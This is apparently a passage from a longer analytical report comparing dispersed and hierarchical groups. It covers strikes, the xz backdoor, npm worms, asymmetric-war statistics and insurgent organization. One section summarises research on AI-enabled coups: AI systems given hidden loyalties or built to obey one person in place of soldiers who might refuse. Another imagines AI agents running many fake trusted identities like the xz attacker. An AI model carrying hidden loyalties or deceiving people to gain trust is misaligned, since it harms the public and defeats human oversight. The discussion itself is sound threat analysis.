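Size helps a group that needs only a minimum number of people to turn up, provided that minimum is comfortably below the expected turnout. If each person independently has a 90% chance of turning up, a plan that needs 80 of a hundred people succeeds about 99.9% of the time. That is better than a plan that needs eight of ten, because the share of people who turn up varies less in a larger group. A plan that needs 95 of a hundred succeeds only about 6% of the time.

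This assumes that people waver independently. But strikers who see colleagues return to work may follow them, so a plan's chance of success can be much lower than in the table.

### The stag hunt

So far each person's reliability has been a fixed number, but people also decide whether to take part by guessing what the others will do. The usual model is the stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who stays when someone else leaves gets nothing.

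This differs from free-riding because a stag hunter wants to contribute if everyone else does, whereas a free rider still would not. The hunters are better off if all of them stay, and then none wants to leave. But if each expects the others to leave, each is right to leave too, so the hunt depends on whether they trust each other to stay.

Trust has to be very strong in a large group. With one companion who is 90% reliable, a hunter does better by staying if a share of the stag is worth more than 1.1 hares. With nine such companions, all nine stay only 39% of the time, so the share has to be worth about 2.6 hares. With ninety-nine, it has to be worth about 34,000. The companions are making the same calculation, so their reliability may collapse once they doubt each other.

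A strike is much like this. Suppose a strike would gain a worker $2,000 if it succeeded and cost her $8,000 if it failed, because she might lose her job. She should join only if she thinks it has more than an 80% chance of success. This assumes that she would gain nothing by staying at work, because her colleagues' contempt would cancel out the raise she would get if the strike succeeded without her. Solidarity can remove the incentive to free-ride in this way, but the workers still face a stag hunt.

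When people write code together, one person's backing out usually does little harm to the others. An engineer who fixes the driver for her network card gets a working laptop even if nobody else ever contributes to Linux. Half an encyclopedia is useful, but a strike joined by only half the workers it needs may win nothing. A programmer can also quit at any time and lose only a few evenings, while a rebel can't undo having rebelled. Linux contributors never had to trust that thousands of others would act on the same day.

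People can make a strike or boycott less risky by promising to join only if, say, 600 others do. The promises only work if they are visible, so they also give the opponent a list of names. A union with legal protection may be able to tolerate that, but exposure can be fatal in a revolt, which is one reason armed groups often keep members from knowing one another.

### The xz backdoor

The features of open-source software add up, but its security depends mostly on its weakest component, because one bad component can expose every computer that runs it.

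Many versions of Linux include xz, a file-compression program that Lasse Collin had maintained for years as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a harmless patch in October 2021 and went on to send useful ones. In the spring of 2022, complaints began arriving from other accounts that the project was moving too slowly and needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. A reply from one of the accounts expressed sympathy and suggested he hand over part of the work. These accounts had almost no other presence online and were probably fakes.

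Jia Tan was merging changes directly by the end of 2022. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. In February 2024, more than two years after the first patch, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux computers without logging in.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in xz, discovered the backdoor nearly five weeks later. He had noticed that a remote login program was using a surprising amount of processing power and traced the cause. Duo, a security company, described the discovery as an accident rather than the result of any official review. TechTarget quoted Freund as writing that Linux distributors had mostly put the bad versions only in pre-release software.

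Debian went back to the old version of xz on the day Freund reported the backdoor. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* notes that going back was harder for some distributors. Update systems normally move only to higher version numbers, so Debian had to label its old copy "5.6.1+really5.4.5".

Openness helped here, because a stranger could trace an odd delay to its source. But part of the malicious code was only in the packaged download, so people reading the public source code couldn't have seen all of it. Jia Tan could also approve their own changes. And if the attacker had used the backdoor to steal data, restoring the old version wouldn't have brought the data back.

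Firms have had similar betrayals and break-ins. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, which sells network-management software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded them. The code went undetected for roughly nine months, compared with five weeks for the backdoor in xz, an open-source compression tool. But this compares only two cases, and nobody knows how many other attacks remain undiscovered.

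### Worms that spread through trusted accounts

A participant can harm the rest without intending to. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread by copying itself through npm, the registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. It stole maintainers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages, so one honest person's stolen account could harm thousands of others. GitHub, which runs npm, reported in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it had removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

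*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another campaign, ChainDrop, started from one maintainer's account in August 2026 and reached more than 430 packages. The two billion in the title is how many times people normally install those packages each month, not the number of infected computers. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such attacks as ordinary.

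GitHub made several changes during 2026:

- Maintainers can require a second approval before a new version goes out.
- When the owner of an important account changes its email address, npm blocks the account from publishing for 72 hours.
- GitHub's automatic update tool waits three days before suggesting a new release, except for security fixes.

In July, npm also stopped running packages' installation scripts by default (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026). ChainDrop came four weeks later, but that doesn't show the measures are useless, because the second approval is optional and users have to upgrade to get the new default.

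A three-day waiting period for new releases works only if someone examines them during that time. Security companies do that now, but if everyone only waited, an attack would still happen, three days later.

Both worms complicate the case for dispersed production, because thousands of independent people wrote the packages, but it took a single company with authority over the registry to remove the infected ones quickly. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* argues that projects mainly lack reviewers and good control over who can do what. It adds that when Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages, announced that it was closing, it linked its open membership to whether it could operate safely.

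### When the opponent can choose whom to buy

Unlike vandals, who turn up more or less at random, the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz, had apparently chosen a tired man working almost alone. No bribe is known to have been involved, but the case is a good guide to how a determined opponent would look for a defector, starting with whoever is easiest to win over and matters most.

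A secret plan can fail if one participant betrays it. If each of a hundred conspirators has an independent 1% chance of being willing to sell the secret, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is, and a government that offers a reward may not need to know whom to ask. Insurgencies are vulnerable to informers in the same way. A strike can survive some defections, but an employer can offer bonuses to the first workers who return and needs to persuade only enough of them to bring the strike below the minimum participation it needs.

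Hiring away contributors does less harm to an encyclopedia, though more than their number suggests. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that the most active 0.1% of Wikipedia's editors, about 4,200 people, had written 44% of the words that readers saw. An opponent who hired them all would seriously damage Wikipedia's future. But others could build on what they had already written, just as others can fork a program after a rival hires its best programmers.

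Requiring two people to approve each release can provide some of this protection for security. Suppose there are fifty projects with two maintainers each, and each maintainer has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If either maintainer can publish alone, there is a 63% chance that at least one project has a maintainer who could poison it. If both must approve, the chance that at least one project has two corrupt maintainers is about 0.5%. The real improvement would be smaller, since a tired maintainer may approve a release without checking it. The requirement also slows honest work, and many projects can't adopt it because they have only one maintainer.

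AI would probably make it easier to find and deceive the most vulnerable participant. Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work to earn Collin's trust, and an organization with thousands of agents could maintain many such identities at once. Such an organization would itself be less vulnerable to bribery, although its agents could cheat for other reasons.

Dispersed people keep most of their protection against betrayal when they write articles, look for proofs or build software that others check before using. They lose much of it when they have to keep a secret, guard every entrance or all act on the same day. How much one defector harms a boycott depends on the boycott's aim. If the aim is to cost a company money, each customer who stays away does some damage, and one who gives in takes away only their own share. If the aim is to force a policy change, the boycott may need a minimum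 number of customers, in which case the company can defeat it by offering discounts to enough of them to bring it below that minimum.

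## How weaker sides outlast stronger states

Rebels have much less protection against betrayal than Linux and Wikipedia do, and their opponents usually have far more soldiers and money, but some rebels still win. People who argue that a determined population can defeat any organization often cite the Taliban and the Vietnamese communists. Judging that argument requires knowing how often rebels win and what kind of victory they achieve.

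### How often the weaker side wins

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) lists 197 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces when the war began. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful countries have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the ratio was still at least five to one. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. With the American figure halved, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

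This measure is crude because it ignores wealth and weapons, and because multiplying population by soldiers exaggerates differences. A country with slightly more than three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent counts as ten times as strong, which is enough to put the war on the list.

In Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars*, published in 2005, the list grew to 200 wars, and the stronger side won 71.5% of them. Its record got worse in every half-century:

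| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The 2001 figure for the last period was slightly lower, at 46% according to Brongers's master's thesis, *A more satisfying view on why big nations lose small wars*. With 43 wars in the period, the difference is about one war.

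His counting method matters more. The 2001 list counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, including the Korean War, which ended in an armistice near the line where it began. So the weaker side *avoided defeat* in about half of the wars since 1950, which is a lower standard than winning. Another choice favoured the stronger side. The book's total includes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which began after 1999. Its percentages add up only if both count as victories for the stronger side, but the Taliban retook Kabul sixteen years after the book came out.

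Many of the weaker sides were also states with regular armies. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 and Israel's defeat of its neighbours in 1967 both count as wins for the weaker side. Arreguín-Toft (2007), in *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric conflicts*, noted that the weaker side is now usually an insurgent or other non-state group, but that was not true for much of the two centuries he studied. The overall percentages are therefore poor evidence about dispersed groups.

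### The test of strategy

Arreguín-Toft thought the result depended mainly on how the two sides' strategies interacted. He sorted strategies into direct and indirect approaches. A direct approach is meant to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as when two armies meet in battle. An indirect approach targets the enemy's will to fight. For the weaker side this means guerrilla warfare, and for the stronger side it means what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians.

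If both sides use the same approach, he argued, nothing blunts the stronger side's advantage and it wins quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the war drags on, and delay favours the weak because the stronger side's leaders have promised a fast victory. The results fit this prediction:

| Approaches | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
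| Opposite | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

Wars between opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7.

The theory is plausible, but the second row contains only 22 wars, of which the weaker side won 14. If three of those had gone the other way, the split would be even. Classifying a war also takes a lot of judgment. Arreguín-Toft used the last phase when the sides changed strategy partway through, and a rough average when they fought in several ways at once. The 2001 article classifies the American war in Vietnam as opposite-approach in a footnote but as same-approach in its list of cases.

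The same list also classifies the French war in Indochina, the Algerian war and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach. The theory therefore wrongly predicts a win for the stronger side in all four of these famous guerrilla successes. Across the whole table, 35 of the weaker side's 49 successes came in same-approach wars.

The theory also explains little of the trend over time. Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9% of the total in the first half-century to 22.2% in the last. The stronger side's chance of winning is about 40 percentage points lower in such wars, so the change in the mix accounts for only six to seven points of the 39-point fall in its success rate. Something besides strategy was helping the weaker side, since its share of victories rose even in same-approach wars, from 7% in 1800–49 to 32% after 1950, according to Adrien Schu's review of *How the Weak Win Wars*, published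 by the French Ministry of Defence.

Foreign support might also explain why weaker sides win, and Arreguín-Toft checked for this. Weaker sides with no outside support were still about three times as likely to win an opposite-approach war as a same-approach one, which suggests that strategy matters even without a sponsor. This doesn't show that sponsors are unimportant, and his yes-or-no measure of support doesn't distinguish a small shipment of rifles from the aid the Soviet Union and China sent to North Vietnam.

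### The side with more at stake

An older explanation, from *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975), puts less weight on strategy. Insurgents fighting a foreign power can't invade its homeland, so its survival is never in danger. For the insurgents, who face occupation, the war is total. The foreign power's government has to justify the war against everything else people at home want, so it can use only part of its strength. Even at the peak of the war in Vietnam, less than a quarter of one percent of the US population was there.

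According to Mack, insurgents win by wearing down the opponent's political ability to continue, and they can do this while losing battles. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, France lost a battle involving only 3% of its forces in Indochina, but the shock destroyed its government's ability to send more. The Tet offensive of 1968 was a military defeat for the Vietnamese communists, but it led Washington to refuse its generals another 200,000 men. At the start of the Algerian war, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that "the only negotiation is war", but within eight years France had conceded everything the rebels first demanded. Mack thought French opinion turned against the war mainly because of the harm it did to the French, and less because of the harm it did to the Algerians.

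Suppose a foreign power's public will tolerate 100 units of total losses, and the war inflicts 10 units a year. The foreign power will leave after ten years. If the insurgents will tolerate 1,000 units and lose 50 a year, they can fight for twenty years, so they win despite losing five times as much each year.

Arreguín-Toft objected that a country's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about winning a war. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa because it believed the route to India, and so its empire, depended on the Cape. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. He also pointed out that if weakness alone produced determination, the weaker side's success rate should not have risen over two centuries.

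These are fair criticisms of the claim that one can infer each side's determination from its size. But Arreguín-Toft's account of Vietnam is close to Mack's. He wrote that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969 and left four years later because the public had turned against the war. As Schu says, Arreguín-Toft thereby concedes that the two sides' willingness to continue decided the outcome. Another weakness of Mack's theory is that determination is hard to measure before one side gives up.

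### When the government can't go home

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010), a study by the American research organization RAND for the US Marine Corps, examined 89 insurgencies. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed results and 16 were still going on in 2006, when the data was collected. So insurgents clearly won about a third of the wars that had ended.

The median insurgency lasted ten years, and the longer one went on, the more likely the government was to win, though the relationship was weak. That seems to contradict Henry Kissinger's remark, which Mack quotes, that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Both can be true because the insurgents faced different kinds of opponents. Most of the governments in RAND's cases were fighting in their own countries, so they had nowhere to withdraw to, and their leaders could lose everything if defeated. Mack was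 writing about foreign powers, which could lose a war and carry on much as before.

A later RAND study, published in 2013, covered 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010, and tested 24 ideas about how to defeat them. The evidence strongly supported 17 and went strongly against one, called "Crush Them". The main comparisons used only 59 of the cases and excluded wars against colonial rule and apartheid as fights "against the tide of history". Leaving them out is reasonable in a study meant to advise governments today, but it removes many of the wars that Mack was trying to explain.

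Christopher Paul, who led the study, summarized it in *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013). Three things were present in every government victory and never all present in a defeat: forces that could adapt, a government and army that showed commitment, and success in cutting the insurgents' supply of money, recruits and equipment. The quality of a government's forces mattered more than their number. Governments with foreign troops or advisers fighting on their side won 14 of 28 cases, about as often as governments without them.

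RAND turned the results into a scorecard of 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. The number of good practices minus the number of bad ones separated every past victory from every past defeat. For *Counterinsurgency Scorecard*, Paul, Clarke and colleagues (2013) asked a panel of experts to score Afghanistan in early 2013. The panel found eight good practices and six bad ones, for a score of +2, equal to the lowest among past winners. The Afghan government fell in a matter of days in 2021.

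The scorecard's perfect fit to past cases isn't very impressive, because its designers had only 59 cases and could choose from nearly 300 recorded factors. The researchers warned that it might not predict current wars. Their panel also identified the main problem, doubting that the Afghan government and its forces would keep up the good practices once foreign troops left. It wanted them to show more commitment.

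### Foreign backers and safe havens

One of the most robust findings of the 2010 RAND study is that insurgents do worse when they lose a state sponsor. In wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won two for every one they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost. Insurgents with a safe haven also did better, but a haven in another country helped only if its government offered it willingly.

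Some of the causation probably runs the other way, since sponsors tend to abandon groups that are already losing. But in Greece, one of RAND's examples, the withdrawal itself seems to have done harm. Yugoslavia had sheltered the Greek communists, but they sided with Stalin in his quarrel with Yugoslavia. It closed its border to them in 1949, and they lost the war that year.

All three guerrilla victories that opened this report depended on help of this kind. Algeria's National Liberation Front had bases in Tunisia and Morocco, North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the Taliban had havens in Pakistan. The helpers were all states with their own chains of command. In a contest with an AI-staffed organization, the nearest equivalent would be a government or company that competes with that organization and lends the dispersed side computing power and a place to work. The dispersed side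 would then depend on that backer's continued interest, as insurgents depend on their sponsors'.

Guerrillas who outlast a foreign army win through patience, which doesn't show that they can make anything better or more cheaply than their opponent. Their victories are relevant to a contest with an AI-staffed organization mainly if that organization would also tire of competing. Even insurgents who win often have firm leaders, as the next section explains.

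### If the stronger side needs fewer people

A long war can exhaust a state as families who lose soldiers vote against the war, conscripts desert, and officials stop carrying out orders they think are hopeless or wrong. Officials' refusal to carry out orders also limits what a government can do to its own citizens. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

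Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this limit. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police, civil servants and workers, who have held some power because enough of them might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could replace the people who might refuse with systems built to obey one person. They describe three ways this could help someone seize power. A head of state could openly staff the army and government with AI loyal to him. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them hidden loyalties before others use them. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

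The paper is about coups, but its reasoning applies to insurgencies too. In the invented example above, suppose machines cut the foreign power's costs from 10 units a year to 4. It can then stay for 25 years, so the insurgents, who can last only 20, give up first. As Arreguín-Toft noted, guerrilla warfare also relies on some restraint by the stronger side, because the guerrillas leave their families and farms within its reach. Part of that restraint comes from soldiers who refuse to harm civilians or who tell journalists what they have seen.

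There are several objections, of varying strength.

- *Refusal has never been a reliable check.* In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other units carried out the order. Still, refusal seems to work often enough to matter. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that mostly nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time, against 26% for violent ones. They thought this was partly because nonviolent campaigns are better at winning over members of the security forces.
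- *Machines need people too.* Somebody has to build, repair and supply them, and if a regime depends on 500 technicians instead of 100,000 soldiers, each technician can do more damage by refusing. But 500 people are much easier to choose, pay well and watch. This objection probably holds for some years and then weakens as AI takes over more of the maintenance.
- *AI systems could refuse.* Developers could train them to obey the law and to reject orders to help with a coup, and Davidson and colleagues recommend this, together with checks for hidden loyalties. It would preserve something like a soldier's conscience, but only if the person giving the orders couldn't retrain the system.
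- *Casualties are only part of what tires a country.* From 2015 to 2020 the United States lost about two dozen service members a year or fewer in Afghanistan, and presidents from both parties still wanted to leave. The war cost a great deal of money and seemed to be getting nowhere. An organization that sends machines might reach the same conclusion.

The last objection seems strongest for foreign wars, where the foreign state can always leave. It hardly applies to people resisting an organization they live under, because a government fighting for its own survival is unlikely to decide that winning isn't worth the money.

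### What drones have changed so far

Recent wars give some early evidence, though most of the drones in them have had human operators. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, according to most estimates, yet both armies were still short of soldiers. Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024. In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that prosecutors had charged more than 100,000 Ukrainian soldiers under desertion laws since the invasion began. Russia kept up its numbers by paying recruits large bonuses. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that it had captured a Russian position and several prisoners using only drones and ground robots. If such operations become routine, desertion will matter less, but so far they are unusual.

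Afghanistan shows how much a government can still depend on its soldiers' willingness to fight. By 2021 American casualties were low and the Afghan army was far better equipped than the Taliban. But the army collapsed that summer, largely because its soldiers, many of them unpaid and expecting to lose, surrendered or went home.

Myanmar is closer to the contest between a dispersed side and a unified one. In October 2023 an alliance of rebel armies began taking towns in the north from the military government, helped by cheap commercial drones that the army was slow to match. The richer army then acquired many more drones of its own, which helped it retake several towns in 2025. But it also relied on drafting civilians, which it began in 2024, and on China, which pressured one rebel group to hand back the city of Lashio in April 2025.

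## Whether winning insurgents are loosely organized

Rebels who outlast a stronger state are a counterexample to the advantage of hierarchy only if they did so without a common command. Whether they did depends on how each group is organized and how the whole movement is organized. A group may have a strict chain of command or let its cells act independently, and a movement may consist of one group or dozens that compete. Writers who describe insurgents as networks often fail to distinguish these two levels, although each army in a movement of rival armies can be strictly hierarchical.

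### The case for networks

In the early 1990s John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt coined the word "netwar" for conflicts, usually short of war, in which one side is a network with no central command. In their 1996 RAND report, *The Advent Of Netwar*, they predicted that netwar might become the main form of conflict within societies in the 21st century. In *Networks and Netwars* (2001), they grouped terrorists, criminal gangs and protesters against the World Trade Organization together because all could gather quickly to attack from many directions, which they called swarming. They thought hierarchies had trouble fighting such opponents and advised governments to build their own networks.

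John Robb, a software executive who had worked in counterterrorism for the US Air Force, applied a similar idea to Iraq. In *The Open-Source War*, Robb (2005) compared the insurgents to open-source programmers because new tactics spread quickly among groups that had no common leader. Homemade bombs, for example, rapidly became more sophisticated. His later book, *Brave New War*, put the number of groups at 70 to 100, according to *David Brooks Writes of "Brave New War" and the Open Source Insurgency*, and none of them was a headquarters that the Americans could destroy.

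The US military estimated that there were 12,000 to 20,000 insurgents and said that it killed or captured 1,000 to 3,000 a month. Robb calculated that at 2,000 a month, a force of 16,000 would be gone in eight months. But the number of attacks had risen since the invasion.

This suggests that the insurgents recruited quickly, that the military had undercounted them, or that many of the people it captured weren't insurgents. None of these requires a loose organization, since a regular army can replace its losses too. The spread of bomb designs is better evidence for Robb's comparison, because groups that agreed on little could still copy each other's designs.

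The comparison with open-source software fails when insurgent groups turn on each other. A programmer who forks a database leaves the original intact, but two armed groups in one district compete for the same villages, recruits and money. From 2006 many Sunni tribesmen and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, the most feared of the groups, and joined local forces that the United States paid. Violence fell steeply. When American troops left in 2011, the government that the Sunni insurgents had tried to bring down was still in power. Robb's account explains why the insurgency was hard to suppress, but it doesn't show that such a loosely organized movement can win.

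### What the sizes of attacks can reveal

In *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency* (*Nature*, 2009), Juan Camilo Bohorquez and colleagues examined more than 54,000 violent events in nine wars and found that the number of people killed per event followed nearly the same pattern in each. The number of attacks that kill x people is roughly proportional to x^−2.5, a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The number that kill *at least* x people then falls as x^−1.5, so for every 1,000 attacks that kill ten or more people, about 350 kill twenty or more and about 30 kill a hundred or more.

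The researchers explained the pattern with a model in which fighters belong to groups that keep merging and breaking up, and larger groups kill more people. They also assumed that the groups decide when to attack by following the news. If the model is right, very different insurgencies share a fluid structure with no central control.

The pattern has held up. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted power laws to 273 conflicts between 1989 and 2016 and found a median exponent of 2.5. The exponents varied widely, with the middle 95% of conflicts ranging from 1.6 to 4.0. With an exponent of 1.6, attacks that kill at least forty people are two-thirds as common as attacks that kill at least twenty. With an exponent of 4.0, they are one-eighth as common.

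But the pattern is weak evidence about how insurgents organize, because it also appears where the fighters were not loosely organized. The 273 conflicts include violence by governments against civilians. Tkacova, Idler and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics*, found an exponent of 2.54 for 3,303 events in Colombia. The rebels in most of these events belonged to the FARC, which had ranks, a written rulebook and a small secretariat at the top. Its regional blocs matched the army's divisions closely enough that the researchers used both to draw their map. They applied the merging-and-splitting model to the army and police as well as the rebels, and took differences in the exponent as a sign of the two sides' relative strength, not their structure.

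A strict hierarchy can also produce a power law. Gulden (2016), in *Inferring Social Network Structure from Incident Size Distribution in Iraq*, modeled an organization with nine levels in which every leader has two or three direct subordinates. If each of its 7,654 members causes one incident, with roughly as many deaths as there are people under that member's command, the many people at the bottom cause small incidents and the few at the top cause huge ones. This gives an exponent of about 2 on the scale that Bohorquez and colleagues used, which is noticeably lower than their 2.5 but well inside the range that Spagat and colleagues found.

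The data also have problems. Gulden points out that the *Nature* study's figures for Iraq included monthly morgue reports, which count many separate killings as one event. When he removed such records, the largest incidents were much rarer than a power law predicts. The data scientist Drew Conway objected in Duck of Minerva's *On The Ecology of Human Insurgency* (2009) that press reports leave out attacks that failed or were called off, and miss many others in the Afghan countryside. He also doubted that insurgents learn much from news of attacks they carried out themselves.

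### Why secret groups keep paperwork

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that secret groups face a trade-off between security and control. Leaders who want to control members have to communicate with them, watch them and keep records, all of which can help the police. Leaders who cut contact are safer, but members may steal, attack the wrong people or do nothing. Modern War Institute's podcast episode *The Terrorist's Dilemma* discusses his book on this trade-off.

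Many leaders accept the risk. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, quote a letter in which al-Qaeda's military commander scolds an explosives expert over travel expenses. The commander had obtained 75,000 rupees for the man's family trip to Egypt, but the man had spent 40,000 on tickets and kept the rest. In 1986 French police seized papers of the Basque separatist group ETA that revealed its internal organization. A year later they caught one of its leaders, who was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

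Shapiro and Siegel collected 90 memoirs, from the 1880s onwards, by members of groups that had used terrorism. In 65 of them the writer described three or more levels of authority, in 57 there were serious conflicts between what leaders and members wanted, and in 25 the writer mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure, such as receipts for food that commanders took from Kenyan villages. The last figure may be too low, because most writers probably found paperwork too dull to mention. But the sample may favor larger groups, since publishers prefer famous ones and a cell that never grew beyond five people is unlikely to produce a memoir.

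Shapiro and Siegel give several reasons why leaders keep records. An attack may fail through bad luck or laziness, and a leader needs a track record to tell which. Recruits are scarce, so leaders have to discipline members they would rather dismiss. Leaders also die or go to prison, and the group loses what they remember. Firms keep personnel files for much the same reasons.

Insurgents can centralize more safely where the police can't reach them. According to Hudson Institute's *How al-Qaeda Works*, al-Qaeda began with a principle of "centralization of decision and decentralization of execution", and its structure changed fundamentally when it lost its haven in Afghanistan after September 2001. It carried out its most destructive attack before losing that haven. Al-Qaeda came to resemble the networks described in netwar theory largely because it was losing.

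### Movements with one dominant group

In *The Structure of Success*, the political scientist Peter Krause studied whole movements instead of single groups, dividing the Palestinian and Algerian national movements into 17 campaigns. He called a movement "hegemonic" if its strongest group had no rival with a third of its members, money or seats in shared institutions. Movements with several strong groups were "united" if those groups had formed an alliance and "fragmented" if they hadn't.

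| Palestinian movement | Campaigns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | 8 | All failures |
| United by an alliance | 1 (1974) | Limited success, recognition at the United Nations |
| Hegemonic | 1 (1986–96) | Moderate success, the Oslo accords |

The Algerian movement won a state only after the National Liberation Front (FLN) had become dominant. Krause's explanation assumes that each group cares most about its own survival and power. A dominant group will run the new state, so it gains from victory. A weaker rival may gain more by timing attacks to ruin the leading group's negotiations, or by attacking the leading group itself.

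In the first two years of its revolt, the FLN killed 6,352 Muslim and 1,035 European civilians. It absorbed most of its rivals and destroyed the last important one by 1958. President de Gaulle then looked for a more moderate Algerian group to negotiate with and couldn't find one. Krause also thinks the FLN's dominance helped it survive its 1957 defeat in the city of Algiers, because no rival could take advantage of the defeat.

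This is hard to reconcile with the idea that groups win by being scattered, but one hegemonic campaign out of ten is thin evidence, and the result depends heavily on how the campaigns are dated. Schulhofer-Wohl (2015), in *Article Review 30*, objected that Krause had no clear rule for where a campaign begins and ends. If the one-year campaign of 1974 were any longer, its limited success would count as evidence for fragmentation. He also questioned whether Fatah really dominated the Palestinians until 1996, since most accounts describe Hamas as a serious rival by then.

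Krause's book *Rebel Power* added the Zionist and Irish movements, for a total of 44 campaigns by 40 groups (Boston College Libraries 2018). Several reviewers in *Roundtable 10-16* (McAllister, Bakke and colleagues 2018) thought it neglected the opponent. Adria Lawrence gave Morocco as a counterexample. France exiled the Moroccan sultan in 1953, the nationalist movement split, and separate urban and rural revolts began. France soon brought the sultan back and granted independence, mainly to concentrate on keeping Algeria. Kathleen Cunningham also found that governments are more likely to make concessions to divided movements, though Krause suggests that these concessions tend to be smaller.

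### Social ties and discipline

Rebel groups need social ties as well as orders to hold together. In *Networks of Rebellion* (2014), Paul Staniland compared groups in Kashmir, Afghanistan, Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia and traced their cohesion to ties that existed before the war. Some ties connect leaders to each other, for example through a party or religious schools, and others connect leaders to villages. Groups with both kinds can build institutions that work centrally and locally. Groups whose leaders trust each other but have few local ties struggle to control villages, while groups with strong village ties but weak ties among leaders tend to split.

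Staniland's successful insurgent groups build a chain of command on top of existing friendships, which complicates both sides of the argument. These cohesive groups are hierarchies, but an organization chart isn't enough to create one, and a government can't easily copy the trust they depend on.

Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) examines who joins insurgencies by comparing the National Resistance Army in Uganda, Renamo in Mozambique, the national organization of Peru's Shining Path, and a Shining Path branch in a coca-growing valley. Groups that could pay recruits, with drug money or foreign aid, attracted opportunists and then had trouble controlling them. Groups with little to offer relied on promises and local ties, so they attracted more committed people. The Ugandan army started poor, kept strict discipline and took the capital in 1986. Rhodesia and then South Africa sponsored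 Renamo, which was notorious for abusing civilians and never took power by force.

Four organizations in three countries are too few to establish a general rule, and Weinstein was trying to explain violence against civilians, not victory. But he identifies an important difference from peer production. Benkler praised projects that let people choose their own tasks, and in those projects a maintainer can reject a bad patch before it does harm. A rebel commander may not learn that a recruit joined to loot until after the recruit has robbed a village.

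### Killing the leader

If insurgents were truly leaderless, killing their leaders should make little difference. Three well-known studies tested this and reached different answers.

- Jenna Jordan, in *When Heads Roll* (2009), examined 298 cases of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004. Groups that lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than groups that hadn't, and older and larger groups were especially resilient.
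- Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that hadn't lost its leader. The effect halved within ten years and may have disappeared after about twenty.
- Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns. Governments whose attempts succeeded were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to win.

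Jordan, Price and Johnston disagree partly because they measured different things. Jordan asked whether a group soon became inactive, and counted senior figures below the top leader. Price asked whether a group ever ended, and counted only the top leader. Johnston asked whether the government won the war.

The choice of comparison group also matters. In an invented example, 20% of strong groups and 60% of weak groups would collapse without any intervention. If governments target only the strong groups and killing their leaders doubles their rate of collapse to 40%, the targeted groups still collapse less often than the others, and a researcher comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the killings had backfired. Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts largely avoids this problem, since whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on luck. It isn't perfect, because governments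 with better intelligence may be better both at finding leaders and at winning wars.

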